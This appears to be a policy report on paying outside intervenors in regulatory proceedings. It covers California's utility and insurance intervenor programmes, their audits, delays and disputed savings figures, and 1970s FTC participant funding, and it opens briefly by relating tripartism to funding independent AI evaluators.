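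Tripartism is a less direct argument for funding evaluators, because an evaluator produces information but usually has no seat in a regulator's negotiations and no right to prosecute. Under tripartism, its findings matter because they let a regulator or watchdog tell a developer that complies from one that evades, and so avoid being too lenient or overzealous. This works only if the findings reach the regulator or watchdog, and under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, results about purely internal models would not.

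Ayres and Braithwaite would accept an association of car-rental firms as the guardian of rules on car quality, because its own interest would make it push for good cars. An evaluator with an interest in the result, by contrast, would be less believable. Who chooses the outsider matters even more than the outsider's interests. Where several watchdogs can each start enforcement, the firm has to worry about the one it has influenced least. But a developer that hires its own evaluator can pick the most lenient one, and a larger field gives it more choice. Paying for more evaluators makes leniency harder to obtain only if someone other than the developer selects them, or if several have the same access and are free to publish.

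## How does California pay people who intervene in utility cases?

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) both hears a case and decides whether an intervenor in it has earned compensation. It makes that decision only after the case has ended. Sections 1801 to 1812 of the state's Public Utilities Code govern the compensation programme.

In the 1970s it was unclear whether a regulator could make such a judgement. The Utility Reform Network (TURN) asked the CPUC to cover its costs in a telephone rate case, and the commission replied that it had no power to pay. California's Supreme Court agreed in 1979, partly because it thought valuing the contributions of the many parties to a rate case was impracticable. The commission then changed its mind and adopted rules in 1983 for compensation in almost all its formal proceedings, as the California Court of Appeal recounted in *New Cingular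 Wireless PCS, LLC v. Public Utilities Commission* (2016). Utilities challenged the rules in court, and the state legislature put the programme into law while the case was pending.

### Qualifying for an award

A claimant must first be a "customer". According to the CPUC's *Requirements for Awards of Compensation*, the term includes anyone who represents the customers of a utility the commission regulates, so a group like TURN qualifies. Local governments did not qualify until the California Legislature's *SB 512* (2016) opened the programme to some of them.

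Early in most cases, the parties meet the judge at a prehearing conference to discuss the issues and the timetable. An intervenor that wants compensation has 30 days from the conference to file a notice of intent and send it to every party. Under Counsel Stack's *California § 1804*, the notice must describe the intervenor's planned work and give an itemised estimate of its claim. The utility therefore learns early who may claim compensation and roughly how much.

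The intervenor must also show, either in the notice or when it files its claim, that taking part without an award would cause it "significant financial hardship". It meets this test if it cannot afford the costs of effective participation without undue hardship. A group can instead show that each member's economic interest is small compared with those costs. This second route fits the problem Olson described, because the members need not be poor.

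If the notice includes evidence of hardship, an administrative law judge rules on it within 30 days, after consulting the commissioner assigned to the case. After a favourable ruling, the intervenor is also presumed eligible in other cases that begin within a year, although other parties can rebut this presumption. The judge may warn the intervenor that its plans overlap with another party's or that it expects too much money. Eligibility does not guarantee payment, even if the judge gives no warning.

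Intervenors therefore work at their own risk, and some share that risk with the people they hire. Small Business Utility Advocates (SBUA) hired a law firm and an outside expert, both on contingency, according to the CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to Small Business Utility Advocates* (2026).

### Claiming after the decision

An eligible intervenor has 60 days after the commission's final decision to file a claim. The claim must describe the intervenor's services, expenses and contribution to the decision. It must also include a timesheet of all hours claimed, according to the CPUC's *The Intervenor Compensation Program*. Commission staff and other parties, including the utility, have 30 days to respond. The commission may audit the intervenor's books. It must rule within 75 days of receiving the claim, or within 50 days of an audit report if that is later.

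The commission judges whether the intervenor made a substantial contribution. By law, its order or decision must have at least partly adopted one or more of the intervenor's factual contentions, legal contentions, or specific policy or procedural recommendations. Taking part in good faith is not enough, and the commission rejected that as a standard in 1998.

An intervenor can receive full compensation even if its work overlaps with that of another party, including the commission's staff, as long as it materially supplements or complements that party's work. Claimants therefore explain in some detail how they divided the work with their allies.

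The commission also checks the hourly rates against market rates for people with similar training and experience. It keeps a range for each type of job and raises the rates each year for the cost of living. It usually pays half the normal rate for time spent traveling and preparing the claim.

### TURN's claim for $53,355

In March 2026 the CPUC ruled on TURN's compensation claim for its work in the last years of a rulemaking on protecting utility customers after disasters and keeping telephone networks running through power cuts. The proposed version of the ruling, *Decision Granting Compensation to The Utility Reform Network*, records what TURN argued and how far it succeeded.

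Some of TURN's successes were easy to trace. During the pandemic, the commission barred telephone companies from disconnecting customers who had not paid. The wireless industry's trade association wanted 30 days' notice before any extension of the ban, TURN proposed at least two weeks, and the commission settled on 14 days. In 2024 TURN protested AT&T's, T-Mobile's and Verizon's disaster plans. Commission staff rejected all three, and their reasons included some of the faults TURN had found.

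TURN recorded 117 hours on the case and sorted them by issue. It also claimed 8.5 hours for preparing the claim. The table shows what the commission paid for each person's time.

| Person and year of work | Hours claimed | Hours paid | Hourly rate paid | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailloux, managing attorney, 2021 | 10.75 | 10.75 | $695 | $7,471.25 |
| Salas, attorney, 2021 | 0.50 | 0.50 | $400 | $200.00 |
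| Salas, 2022 | 2.75 | 2.25 | $415 | $933.75 |
| Costa, policy director, 2022 | 6.75 | 2.25 | $620 | $1,395.00 |
| Villanueva, managing attorney, 2022 | 13.25 | 2.75 | $425 | $1,168.75 |
| Villanueva, 2024 | 13.75 | 13.75 | $505 | $6,943.75 |
| Fitzpatrick, policy analyst, 2024 | 20.25 | 20.25 | $325 | $6,581.25 |
| Long, legal director, 2025 | 10.75 | 7.00 | $880 | $6,160.00 |
| Green, attorney, 2025 | 38.25 | 24.00 | $275 | $6,600.00 |
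| Green, preparing the claim, 2025 | 8.50 | 8.50 | $137.50 | $1,168.75 |
| Total | 125.50 | 92.00 | | $38,622.50 |

The commission refused to pay TURN for 33.5 hours of work, of which 18.25 were on compliance and enforcement and 15.25 were on extending the rules to more places and customers. The commission had closed the rulemaking without deciding either question, so it found that this work had not contributed to any decision. It allowed TURN to claim the hours again in a new rulemaking if they prove useful there.

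The refused hours account for $14,697.50 of the $14,732.50 reduction. The other $35 came from the legal director's rate. The 3.46% increase for 2025 would have raised his approved 2024 rate from $860 to $889.76. But the top of his range was $884.24, which the commission rounded down to $880, $5 less than TURN had requested. The commission took nothing off for duplication, although TURN had written two of its filings jointly with the Center for Accessible Technology. No party opposed the claim, and TURN received 72% of what it had asked for.

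In May 2026, by contrast, a separate *Decision Granting Compensation to The Utility Reform Network* (2026) awarded TURN the full $289,380 it had claimed in another rulemaking.

### Losing the main point and still getting paid

TURN's largest single item was 28.5 hours on LifeLine, which gives low-income households cheaper telephone service. TURN wanted the commission to keep the rulemaking open until it had written permanent disaster protections for LifeLine customers. The commission refused, closed the rulemaking and then denied TURN's request for a rehearing. But it conceded TURN's narrower point that LifeLine protections had been within the scope of the rulemaking, changed its written explanation and paid for all 28.5 hours.

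The commission awarded TURN compensation for an argument it considered and mostly rejected, but not for two arguments it declined to consider. The new rulemaking raises some of the same questions as TURN's unpaid work, which suggests they were worth asking.

SBUA also lost its main request, which was for the commission to measure whether small businesses could afford their utility bills, as it already did for households. The commission said this was infeasible under a system designed for homes. It acknowledged that the affordability of small businesses' bills deserved attention, and noted that utilities' regular reports on costs and rates now included sample bills for these customers, a change SBUA had supported. SBUA received $65,340.13 of the $78,513.63 it had claimed. Its filings show that it supported the sample bills, but they are weaker evidence that the bills would not have been included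 without it.

The commission has long taken a broad view of what counts as a contribution. In 1980 it wrote that a party could change a case by raising a new issue at the prehearing conference, or contribute more by questioning one important witness than by presenting a whole case. In 1989 it paid San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace for its work in a case about the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The case ended in a settlement, and the commission thought the group had drawn attention to particular safety issues, though it had not adopted the group's position.

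This approach makes ambitious requests less risky for an intervenor. It also gives the intervenor a reason to add specific, modest requests that the commission can easily grant, such as two weeks' notice.

### The AT&T merger case

In 2011 AT&T planned to buy T-Mobile USA. The CPUC opened an investigation into how the merger would affect California, and invited TURN, the Center for Accessible Technology and others to take part. TURN won a series of procedural disputes. AT&T argued that the commission had no authority to regulate wireless companies, but the investigation went ahead. TURN also obtained thousands of pages of confidential data, including a financial model of the merger, which its economist used to analyze the deal in detail.

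The commission never ruled on that analysis. AT&T dropped the merger in November 2011 for reasons unrelated to the California case, and in August 2012 the commission dismissed its investigation as moot. In doing so, it confirmed all its earlier procedural rulings and invited claims for compensation. It later awarded $255,944.03 to TURN and $20,286.42 to the Center for Accessible Technology, the full amounts they had requested. New Cingular Wireless and other AT&T companies challenged the awards in the Court of Appeal, arguing that nobody could have contributed substantially to a decision on the merits because the commission had never made one.

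The court rejected that argument in 2016. The statute mentions procedural recommendations, so an intervenor can earn an award by winning a procedural point, as long as the ruling is part of the case's final resolution. The court also noted that the commission had been paying intervenors in abandoned cases since 1981, when several utilities withdrew plans for a coal plant just before the hearing.

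The court still cancelled both awards. The commission had relaxed the law's definition of a substantial contribution because it thought the definition conflicted with the law's general aim of encouraging participation, but the court found no conflict. The court also noted that when the commission adopts only a procedural recommendation, or only part of an argument, the law limits payment to the reasonable cost of preparing and presenting that recommendation or argument. It could not tell whether the commission had applied this limit.

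In 2017 the commission awarded the same amounts again, this time reasoning that the groups' work would have influenced a decision on the merits if the commission had made one. The California Court of Appeal cancelled these awards too in *New Cingular Wireless PCS, LLC v. Public Utilities Commission* (2018). The court accepted that both groups had contributed substantially, but held that the commission must connect the money to actual orders or decisions. If the timesheets do not allow an exact match, the commission must reduce the claim in reasonable proportion.

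Suppose an intervenor spends 200 hours winning procedural motions and 800 hours on an economic study, and then the company withdraws. Under the commission's approach, the intervenor could claim all 1,000 hours. After the 2018 ruling, it can claim the 200, plus any of the other 800 it can reasonably connect to an order.

TURN and the Center for Accessible Technology objected that this would leave most of their work unpaid, even though they had won the procedural rulings to do the analysis. The court accepted that the result might seem unfair to them, but it found that the legislature had deliberately tied payment to successful advocacy and said only the legislature could change that.

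Other groups' claims in the same investigation had very different results. The CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to The Greenlining Institute*, a proposed ruling, would give Greenlining $154,100.50 of the $165,633.75 it claimed. A coalition that included the National Asian American Coalition claimed $242,243, but the CPUC awarded it $42,505.15, or 82% less. The commission was not necessarily inconsistent, since the groups' contributions to the investigation may have differed greatly.

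### Who bears the cost and who controls the award

Customers normally pay for the awards. Section 1807, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Public Utilities Code*, requires the utility to pay an award within 30 days. The commission must then immediately adjust rates so that the utility recovers the full amount within a year. Shareholders lose almost nothing, so the award itself does not punish the utility for making a weak case.

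The arrangement is different when no single utility is the subject of the case. In the disaster rulemaking, for example, the CPUC itself was to pay TURN's award. When a utility is responsible for paying, an intervenor may not receive its full award if the utility becomes insolvent. When Sacramento Natural Gas Storage went bankrupt, a neighbourhood association that had won an award against it received only a fraction of the money. A special provision in the law now lets the commission make up the difference from the fees it collects.

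AT&T argued that the commission had no authority over wireless companies' rates. If that was right, AT&T had more reason than most utilities to fight an award, because a rate adjustment can only reimburse a company whose rates the commission controls.

The commission decides how much an intervenor is paid and when. It judges how much the intervenor helped it reach its decision, which favours arguments that persuaded the commissioners. An intervenor that gives an accurate warning but fails to convince them may get nothing for that work. The courts will correct a misreading of the law, but they leave the commission wide discretion over what counts as a substantial contribution.

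Intervenors can wait a long time for payment despite the 75-day deadline. The deadline for TURN's disaster claim was 30 December 2025, but the commission did not rule until March 2026. The proposed decision gave TURN interest from the deadline until payment. SBUA waited 174 days for a ruling. TURN's claim included work from September 2021, more than four years before the ruling. TURN might have been able to claim for some of that work sooner, because the commission accepts claims once a decision has resolved the relevant issue.

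The utility can oppose a claim or challenge an award in court, but it cannot direct the money to a friendlier intervenor or legally refuse to pay the one the commission has chosen. It can still influence payment indirectly, because it can often withdraw its application. Since the 2018 ruling, a utility that withdraws before the commission has decided anything of substance may leave its opponents unpaid for most of their work, whatever its reason for withdrawing.

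## What has California's money bought, and what has gone wrong?

From 2008 to 2012 the CPUC awarded intervenors $25.5 million, about $5 million a year. In one ruling, it credited a single intervenor with saving a utility's customers an estimated $354 million, so the programme would be cheap even if such estimates were several times too high. But the estimates are hard to check, and the commission usually pays late. California also compensates intervenors in insurance cases, under a separate law and regulator, and one group receives almost all of that money.

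### The 2013 audit

The figures for those five years come from the California State Auditor's *California Public Utilities Commission* (2013), an audit that a state legislative committee requested. The auditors counted 337 claims and studied 20 of the rulings in detail. They concluded that the commission had generally followed state law, despite administrative weaknesses.

The commission granted 62 of the claims in full, rejected six and adjusted the other 269, nearly always downwards. It cut $4.9 million in total, or 16% of what intervenors had asked for. In the 20 rulings that the auditors studied, intervenors had claimed $6.1 million and the commission cut $788,000, mostly because it thought the hourly rates or the number of hours were too high. Only $131,000 of the $788,000, about 2% of the sum claimed, was cut for lack of a substantial contribution. Either nearly all the work was useful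 or the commission applied the test generously. We can't tell which from the audit, partly because the auditors didn't select the 20 rulings at random.

Most of the weaknesses were in bookkeeping. On one $318,000 award, the commission's accountants added $22,100 in interest when the auditors thought $560 was due. The commission could not show that it had checked the qualifications of intervenors' staff. The former director of the Utility Consumers' Action Network (UCAN), a San Diego group, had claimed fees as an attorney while his law licence was inactive. Another intervenor completed a case and claimed more than $45,000 before the commission told it that it had never been eligible.

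Lateness was a bigger problem. The commission met the 75-day deadline for only 20 claims, or 6%, and ruled on 101 claims more than six months late. A former coordinator of the programme blamed the judges' heavy caseloads, and the chief judge pointed to claims that arrived in clusters. The auditors replied that the commission had never analysed where claims were delayed or asked the legislature for a longer deadline.

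The auditors cited the commission's own rulings as evidence that customers benefited. TURN received $784,000 for the case with the estimated $354 million benefit, and UCAN received $586,000 for one in which the commission put the savings at about $130 million. That is roughly $450 and $220 in savings for each dollar awarded. However, the commission also had a Division of Ratepayer Advocates, whose goal was the lowest rate consistent with safe and reliable service. The division had 137 authorised posts and took part in 176 proceedings in 2012, so some of the savings might have come from its work alone.

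### The queue in January 2026

On 27 January 2026, the commission had 104 claims awaiting a ruling, according to the CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026). They totaled $21.4 million, nearly as much as the commission awarded in total from 2008 to 2012, although the 2026 figure counts requests rather than awards and prices had risen in between. The eight largest claims made up half of the $21.4 million.

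| Claimant | Date filed | Amount requested | Days waiting | Days past the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TURN | 20 February 2025 | $3,091,217 | 341 | 266 |
| TURN | 24 November 2025 | $2,796,854 | 64 | Not yet due |
| UCAN | 21 February 2025 | $1,943,712 | 340 | 265 |
| TURN | 25 November 2025 | $771,629 | 63 | Not yet due |
| Protect Our Communities Foundation | 23 December 2024 | $596,587 | 400 | 325 |
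| California Environmental Justice Alliance | 20 February 2025 | $572,475 | 341 | 266 |
| TURN and Natural Resources Defense Council | 28 June 2024 | $509,228 | 578 | 503 |
| San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace | 13 February 2024 | $481,535 | 714 | 639 |

The commission should have ruled on TURN's largest claim by 6 May 2025. Of the 104 claims, 78 had passed the 75-day limit, 38 of them by more than six months. The oldest, from the Green Power Institute, had been pending for 1,110 days.

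These numbers exaggerate the usual wait. A claim that takes 600 days to decide stays on the list ten times as long as one that takes 60, so a list made on any single day includes a disproportionate share of slow claims. A single claimant, the Green Power Institute, also filed 11 of the 21 claims that were more than a year old. The list therefore can't show whether the commission has become slower since the audit, only that it was still routinely missing its deadline.

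The delays continued later in the year. The CPUC's *New Filings Week of September 21, 2026* (2026) lists a judge's proposed ruling of 23 September that would compensate Small Business Utility Advocates for its work on a December 2025 decision. Even if the group had used all of its 60 days to file a claim, the commission's ruling would normally have been due by mid-May.

### Insurance rates under Proposition 103

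Proposition 103, which California's voters passed in 1988, requires insurers to get the state insurance commissioner's approval for their rates on car, home and some business policies. Consumers can challenge a proposed rate, and the insurer must pay their reasonable costs if they make a substantial contribution. Harvey Rosenfield, who wrote the measure, founded Consumer Watchdog, the group that uses this right most.

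Consumer Watchdog received about $1.43 million in 2025, or 96.8% of the intervenor fees awarded, as Araullo reports in *Consumer Watchdog received 97% of California intervenor fees in 2025, data shows*. The only other recipient, an arm of the Consumer Federation of California, got $47,500. An insurers' trade association called the programme a "cash cow" and complained that Consumer Watchdog has no members and wrote the law to benefit itself.

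Consumer Watchdog's fees had more than doubled from $643,530.15 in 2024, but its workload didn't necessarily double. The group told Insurance Journal that the money covered work going back to 2021, including cases in which the commissioner had delayed payment (*Consumer Group Got $1.4M Intervening in California Rate Filings, CDI Says*, 2026). A table of the year's awards that the group compiled supports this. The department granted the fees for 16 of the 23 cases listed on a single day, 23 May 2025.

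### How Consumer Watchdog counts $2.35 billion

The same table credits the group's interventions with saving policyholders $2.35 billion. Its entries don't come with a formula, but they follow the gap between what the insurer requested and what the commissioner approved:

claimed saving ≈ (rate increase requested − rate increase approved) × premiums affected

This gives Consumer Watchdog credit for the whole reduction, although the Department of Insurance also examines each request and proposes a rate of its own. Another estimate counts only the reduction below the department's proposal, or below the insurer's request if that is lower. In State Farm's 2024 car insurance case, the approved increase was 5.7 percentage points below the request, and the group claimed savings of $326 million, or about $57 million a point. The approved increase was 3.79 points below the department's proposal, which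 makes the saving about $217 million. The last column of the table below shows this second estimate for five cases.

| Case | Insurer's request | Group's proposal | Department's proposal | Approved | Saving claimed | Saving from the lower of request and department's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm, car | 23.4% | 17.65% | 21.49% | 17.7% | $326 million | $217 million |
| Farmers, home | 20.0% | 9.25% | 17.1% | 12.5% | $276 million | $169 million |
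| CSAA, car | 28.0% | 7.3% | 9.0% | 9.5% | $525 million | None |
| Liberty, home | 29.1% | 13.4% | 18.5% | 16.5% | $31.1 million | $4.9 million |
| Liberty Mutual Fire, car | 41.9% | 32.7% | 42.1% | 32.5% | $38.4 million | $38.4 million |

In the CSAA case, the clearest example of the problem, Consumer Watchdog counts $525 million in savings even though the department had proposed a smaller increase than the commissioner finally approved. Across the 15 cases where the group claims a saving and lists the department's figure, measuring savings against that figure leaves roughly a third of the claimed amount, or about $660 million. The result is approximate because some cases combine several companies whose premiums the table doesn't give separately.

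A third could also be too low. The department may have lowered its proposal after reading the group's analysis, or it might have settled closer to the insurer's request if nobody else had objected. Even $660 million would be about 450 times the $1.47 million in fees that the group lists for all 23 cases. The overcounting therefore weakens the $2.35 billion claim much more than the case for paying someone to intervene.

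Consumer Watchdog (2026) also reported that, in filings approved from 2022 to 2025, the commissioner granted 94% of the increase requested for home insurance and 88% for car insurance when no member of the public intervened. When the group took part, the shares were 68% and 65%. But Consumer Watchdog chooses which requests to challenge and has good reason to choose the most inflated ones, which the department would probably have cut more than others even without a challenge.

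Settlements make it even harder to tell who achieved what. Of the 16 cases with claimed savings, 15 ended in an agreement rather than a contested ruling, so no judge had to explain whose evidence justified the final rate. Kristin Rosi, formerly the department's chief administrative law judge, is suing over her dismissal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California judge says she was fired after objecting to settlements with insurers* (2026). She says she was fired for objecting to settlements made without public hearings, which she believes Proposition 103 requires. Rex Frazier, who heads an insurers' association, disputes her reading of the law. Rosenfield says Consumer Watchdog had protested against such settlements for more than two decades but had to accept them or stop participating.

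A lower rate is also not necessarily a better decision. The insurer loses what policyholders save, and it may stop selling policies if it can't charge enough to cover its claims. To judge whether intervention improved a decision, one would need to know what rate the insurer's costs justified, and the three sides disagree about that. It would help if the department recorded its own proposal before seeing the intervenor's analysis, because later changes could then show whether the intervenor had persuaded it.

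### Does intervention cause delay?

Insurers say that intervenors slow decisions and earn more by doing so. Legal Newsline's *‘Rewarding delay:’ CA insurance ‘intervenor’ collected big fees in ‘25* reports that a coalition of business groups, citing department data, put the average review at 256 days without an intervenor and 529 days with one. The coalition noted that a review is supposed to take 60 days.

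If an insurer deserves a rate increase worth $120 million a year, it loses about $90 million over the extra 273 days. Policyholders keep that money at first, but insurers argue that rates below the cost of claims have led companies to offer less cover in California.

This comparison has the same flaw as Consumer Watchdog's. Intervenors challenge only a small fraction of filings, and large, disputed requests would take longer to review whoever was involved. Even without intervenors, the average review takes more than four times as long as it should, so much of the delay must have other causes. Still, answering an intervenor's questions and expert analysis takes time, and the intervenor earns fees by the hour. Intervention probably adds some delay, but we can't tell from the averages how much of the 273 days it explains.

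### Why the same groups keep winning awards

TURN received half of the money the CPUC awarded between 2008 and 2012, and the ten largest recipients together received 84%. In January 2026, TURN's claims made up 42% of the money requested in the queue, not counting a claim it shared with the Natural Resources Defense Council.

Experienced intervenors tend to recover more of what they claim. In the years the audit covered, TURN recovered 94% of its claims, while intervenors outside the top ten recovered 67%. A group that has filed more than a hundred claims knows how to record its hours and which arguments the commission will pay for, and it may also do better work. A utility's lawyers and accountants appear before the commission in case after case, and customers benefit when the groups opposing the utility do too.

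The utility programme has also supported much smaller interests. The auditors studied rulings from 15 proceedings and found groups representing disabled people, low-income households and, in one case, residents who wanted to protect a single road. As many as ten intervenors claimed compensation in one proceeding. The insurance programme lacks this variety, so its policyholders depend far more on one organisation's judgement.

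Ayres and Braithwaite expected that if a group's leaders stopped serving its members, the members would replace them or a rival group would take its place. Insurers say Consumer Watchdog has no members, and it has almost no rivals for the money. It did need the department to recertify it as an intervenor in 2024, which provides some check, but the department is also the regulator whose decisions it contests.

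TURN had a similar problem with the CPUC. Awards provided 89% of its revenue in 2011–12, so the commission it argued against also controlled most of its budget. The auditors reported no sign that TURN had softened its positions, but they weren't looking for one. Awards made up less than 1% of revenue for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a national environmental group, so it could oppose the commission with little financial risk.

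### Who can afford to wait?

Late payment keeps some groups from taking part at all. Westbrook and colleagues found that many small non-profits, community groups and Native American tribes struggle to pay lawyers and experts up front and then wait months or years to be reimbursed.

The case over Sunrise Powerlink, a power line between Imperial and San Diego counties, began in December 2005 and ended three years later, and the commission made its awards in 2009. The Center for Biological Diversity took out two loans for the work and agreed to repay them from any award it received. In another case, a community group that couldn't raise enough for a lawyer found one willing to work unpaid and risk getting nothing. Groups without a willing lender or lawyer would probably never appear in the commission's records, so we can't tell from the number of claims how many groups stayed away.

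Even established groups have to finance new cases while they wait for payment from old ones. UCAN's claim for $1.94 million comes from proceedings on applications that San Diego Gas & Electric and Southern California Gas filed in May 2022. By July 2026, UCAN was among the groups challenging San Diego Gas & Electric's proposed rates for 2028. The groups were hiring experts to review thousands of pages, KPBS reported in *Consumer advocacy groups formally challenge SDG&E’s proposal to raise rates in 2028* (2026).

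The wait is similar in insurance. In Consumer Watchdog's table, the median time from the approval of a rate to the award of fees was 385 days, and the longest was 898. Consumer Watchdog calls the difficulty of getting paid a primary barrier to other groups. This explanation helps it answer the complaint about its near-monopoly, but it is plausible, because waiting is easiest for large organisations with other income and for specialists whose earlier awards can pay for current work. Late payment may therefore be one reason the same groups keep winning awards.

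Interest on late awards makes up for some of the delay, but groups still have to pay salaries while they wait. Several states are now moving towards up-front grants, or a mix of early funding and later review. These would help newcomers more than raising California's hourly rates would, although the state would pay for some work before anyone could tell whether it was useful.

### The insurance commissioner's attempt to change the rules

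In September 2025 Insurance Commissioner Ricardo Lara proposed changes intended to spread the fees among more groups and speed up decisions. The changes would clarify the test for substantial contribution, publish more about intervenors' work and pay, set timelines for judges, and put case documents online. His department began formal rulemaking in November and amended the text in February 2026. A coalition of 24 industry and consumer groups supported the changes.

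A different coalition, of 32 consumer, labour and other public-interest groups, asked him to withdraw the rules. According to Consumer Watchdog's *Thirty-two Groups Urge Insurance Commissioner to Withdraw Proposed Intervenor Regulations* (2026), the coalition feared that the amended text would end challenges to increases below 7%, so that insurers could repeatedly ask for 6.9%. Consumer Watchdog said that such cases had produced more than half of the $6 billion it claimed to have saved over the years. But in its table for 2025, requests below 7% account for only about $12 million of the $2.35 billion.

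The coalition also objected that the commissioner could refuse to pay for finished work, for instance because it duplicated his staff's or he disagreed with the analysis. If the coalition read the text correctly, this would work against Lara's aim of attracting new groups. Consumer Watchdog could spread the risk of not being paid across many cases, but a newcomer with one case could lose everything it had spent.

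The rules then went to the Office of Administrative Law, the state agency that checks whether regulations comply with California law. Lara had added a letter and 26,000 pages of other material after the public hearings ended, and the group complained that nobody outside the department had been able to comment on these additions. Consumer Watchdog (2026) announced in June that he had withdrawn the rules before the agency finished its review, and that he had promised to take comments on the new material and resubmit the rules.

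In October 2026 the department introduced a voluntary review that insurers can go through before they apply for a new rate (Insurance Journal, *California Adds Voluntary Review Before Insurers File Rate Applications*, 2026). Later that month, Balber attacked new regulations that create an alternative route to approval, arguing that they would have blocked $2.6 billion in past savings (Consumer Watchdog, *Insurance Commissioner Silences Public Input on Rising Insurance Rates*, 2026).

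Voters chose Jane Kim, a lawyer and consumer advocate, to replace Lara when he leaves office in January 2027. She plans to review his reforms, according to *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms* (Jergler, 2026).

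## Why did US federal agencies start paying participants, and why did they stop?

In *Great Expectations and Mismatched Compensation*, Tobias counts fourteen US federal agencies that have paid members of the public to take part in their proceedings. Most of the payments came in the 1970s, and the practice had effectively ended by 1982. California state law still requires utilities to pay, but the federal agencies paid from their own budgets, so they depended on Congress for the money and, as courts came to require, for permission to spend it.

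### A power the FTC had not asked for

By the early 1970s, consumer and environmental groups had won broad rights to take part in federal proceedings, but many could not afford to use them. Environmental Law Reporter's *Agency Funding of Indigent Public Interest Intervenors in Administrative Proceedings* (1976) put lawyers' fees in a complicated case at more than $100,000 and expert witnesses at up to $50,000. Foundations that had helped start many of these groups were narrowing their grants. The groups lost another source of money in 1975, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Alyeska Pipeline Service Co. v. Wilderness Society* that courts could not make the losing side pay the legal fees of a group that sued in the public interest, unless a statute allowed it.

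The Magnuson-Moss Act of the same year expanded the power of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to write rules for whole industries. It also made the FTC's hearings more like trials, with cross-examination of witnesses. Legislators reconciling the House and Senate versions of the bill added a clause that let the FTC cover the legal fees, expert fees and other costs of people who could not otherwise take part effectively. The FTC had not sought or expected this power, according to Boyer's *Funding Public Participation In Agency Proceedings*, a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure.

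The FTC could fund an applicant only if a fair decision required hearing the interest it represented, nobody else would represent that interest adequately, and the applicant could not afford the cost of taking part. The agency awarded the grants up front, based on the application, and recipients did not have to show afterwards that their work had influenced the rule.

Boyer argues that the clause combined two conflicting aims. Rulemaking can be a technical inquiry into how common a bad practice is and what a remedy would cost, in which case the money should go to skilled lawyers, economists and survey researchers. It can also be a democratic process in which affected people say what they want, and then the money should go to groups with a real following, even if they know little about regression analysis. Congress did not tell the FTC which aim mattered more. The FTC leaned towards expertise,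 and its critics in Congress later attacked it for paying too few small businesses and too many Washington-based groups.

### Who decided, and how independently?

The FTC first gave the programme to its Bureau of Consumer Protection, whose lawyers also investigated industries, drafted the proposed rules and argued for them at the hearings. These lawyers had reasons to misuse the money. Their research budgets were tight, and a consumer group could pay for a survey that they couldn't afford. A witness from an independent group would seem more credible than one the lawyers had called, and a group demanding a stricter rule would make the lawyers' version look moderate.

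A committee of officials advised the bureau's director on each application, partly to guard against this. Boyer examined the files of 84 decisions made before February 1978. The committee had a recommendation from the staff in 43 of them, and the FTC followed it in 31, or 72%. It followed the officials who presided over the hearings slightly more often, in 60 of 76 cases, or 79%. Those percentages are weak evidence of whose opinion counted for more, because the staff and the presiding officials disagreed in only five of the 42 cases where both gave a view. In nine of those 42 cases, the FTC rejected a recommendation on which both agreed, which is a better sign of independence.

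The staff had more influence over who applied. The FTC did little at first to publicise the programme, so many groups heard of it only from staff lawyers, who encouraged some to apply and advised them on what evidence to bring. Michael Hirsh, a television producer who had worked on a critical documentary about funeral homes, applied for funding to question witnesses at a hearing in Chicago. The presiding official objected that he was not a lawyer and had no link to a consumer group. The bureau's acting director then gave a different reason for turning him down, that his application lacked detail. Hirsh believed, based on sources inside the FTC, that he lost the money because he had refused to testify in favour of part of the rule. Boyer did not establish whether he was right, but the changing explanations made the suspicion hard to dispel.

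The FTC published detailed guidelines in 1977 and restricted contact between staff and applicants. In 1978 it moved the programme to its general counsel's office. The Administrative Conference (ACUS) concluded in Recommendation 79-5 that the system had by then become efficient and faithful to the statute. It advised agencies to keep funding decisions away from the office developing the staff's position, pay some money in advance, and audit both the spending and the quality of the work.

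Boyer is less convinced that separating the administrators from the staff helps. He found that administrators who worked near the staff knew the staff's biases and could discount them, while an outside office might not notice them. He thought having enough money and expertise to run the programme mattered more than where it sat in the organisation. This fits the FTC's early years, when part-time committee members had no time to read applications and no expert to judge the proposed surveys. But an excluded critic has little reason to trust administrators who work near the staff, because the critic cannot see how much they discounted the staff's biases.

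### Where $1.8 million went

By February 1979 the FTC had authorised about $1.8 million for participants in 17 proceedings, an average of roughly $106,000 per proceeding. The table shows some of the largest and smallest totals, and how much of each went on lawyers' fees.

| Proposed rule | Total authorised | Share for lawyers' fees |
|---|---|---|
| Children's advertising | $325,690 | 20% |
| Mobile homes | $154,559 | 30% |
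| Food advertising | $153,075 | 30% |
| Credit practices | $141,996 | 40% |
| Funeral practices | $141,363 | 55% |
| Hearing aids | $95,881 | 81% |
| Protein supplements | $33,970 | 12% |
| Prescription drugs | $2,070 | 30% |

As in California, groups that had won money before tended to win it again. Ten groups applied in three or more proceedings, and the FTC approved 35 of their 42 applications. Only three of the 16 people who applied as individuals received anything. The guidelines favoured applicants who knew the subject and had experience of FTC rulemaking, and a previous grant was good evidence of both. The FTC also came to prefer one consumer representative for a whole series of hearings over a different local group in each city, because a lawyer who arrived halfway through could not use earlier testimony to question a witness. This policy left less room for small groups, which could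 not spare anyone for months of travel.

Some recipients did little more than pass money to lawyers and consultants. The consumer affairs committee of the Washington chapter of Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal political organisation, had been operating on about $2,000 a year. Between 1976 and 1979 the FTC authorised about $200,000 for its work on six rules. *Kept Critics*, a hostile article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objected that the organisation had a budget of more than $1.6 million and did not need public money. That was the national organisation's budget, and the committee that applied was poor. The statute did not specify whether a poor branch of a richer organisation should qualify.

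Consumers Union posed a similar problem. It had a budget of nearly $24 million, almost all of which went to publishing *Consumer Reports*. Its Washington director told a Senate subcommittee that diverting too much to advocacy would eventually destroy the business that funded both the magazine and the advocacy. Reason replied that companies facing an FTC rule could say the same about their own legal costs. The comparison is partly fair, but a company at a hearing is defending its own profits, whereas *Consumer Reports* subscribers would share any benefit with millions of people who had paid nothing.

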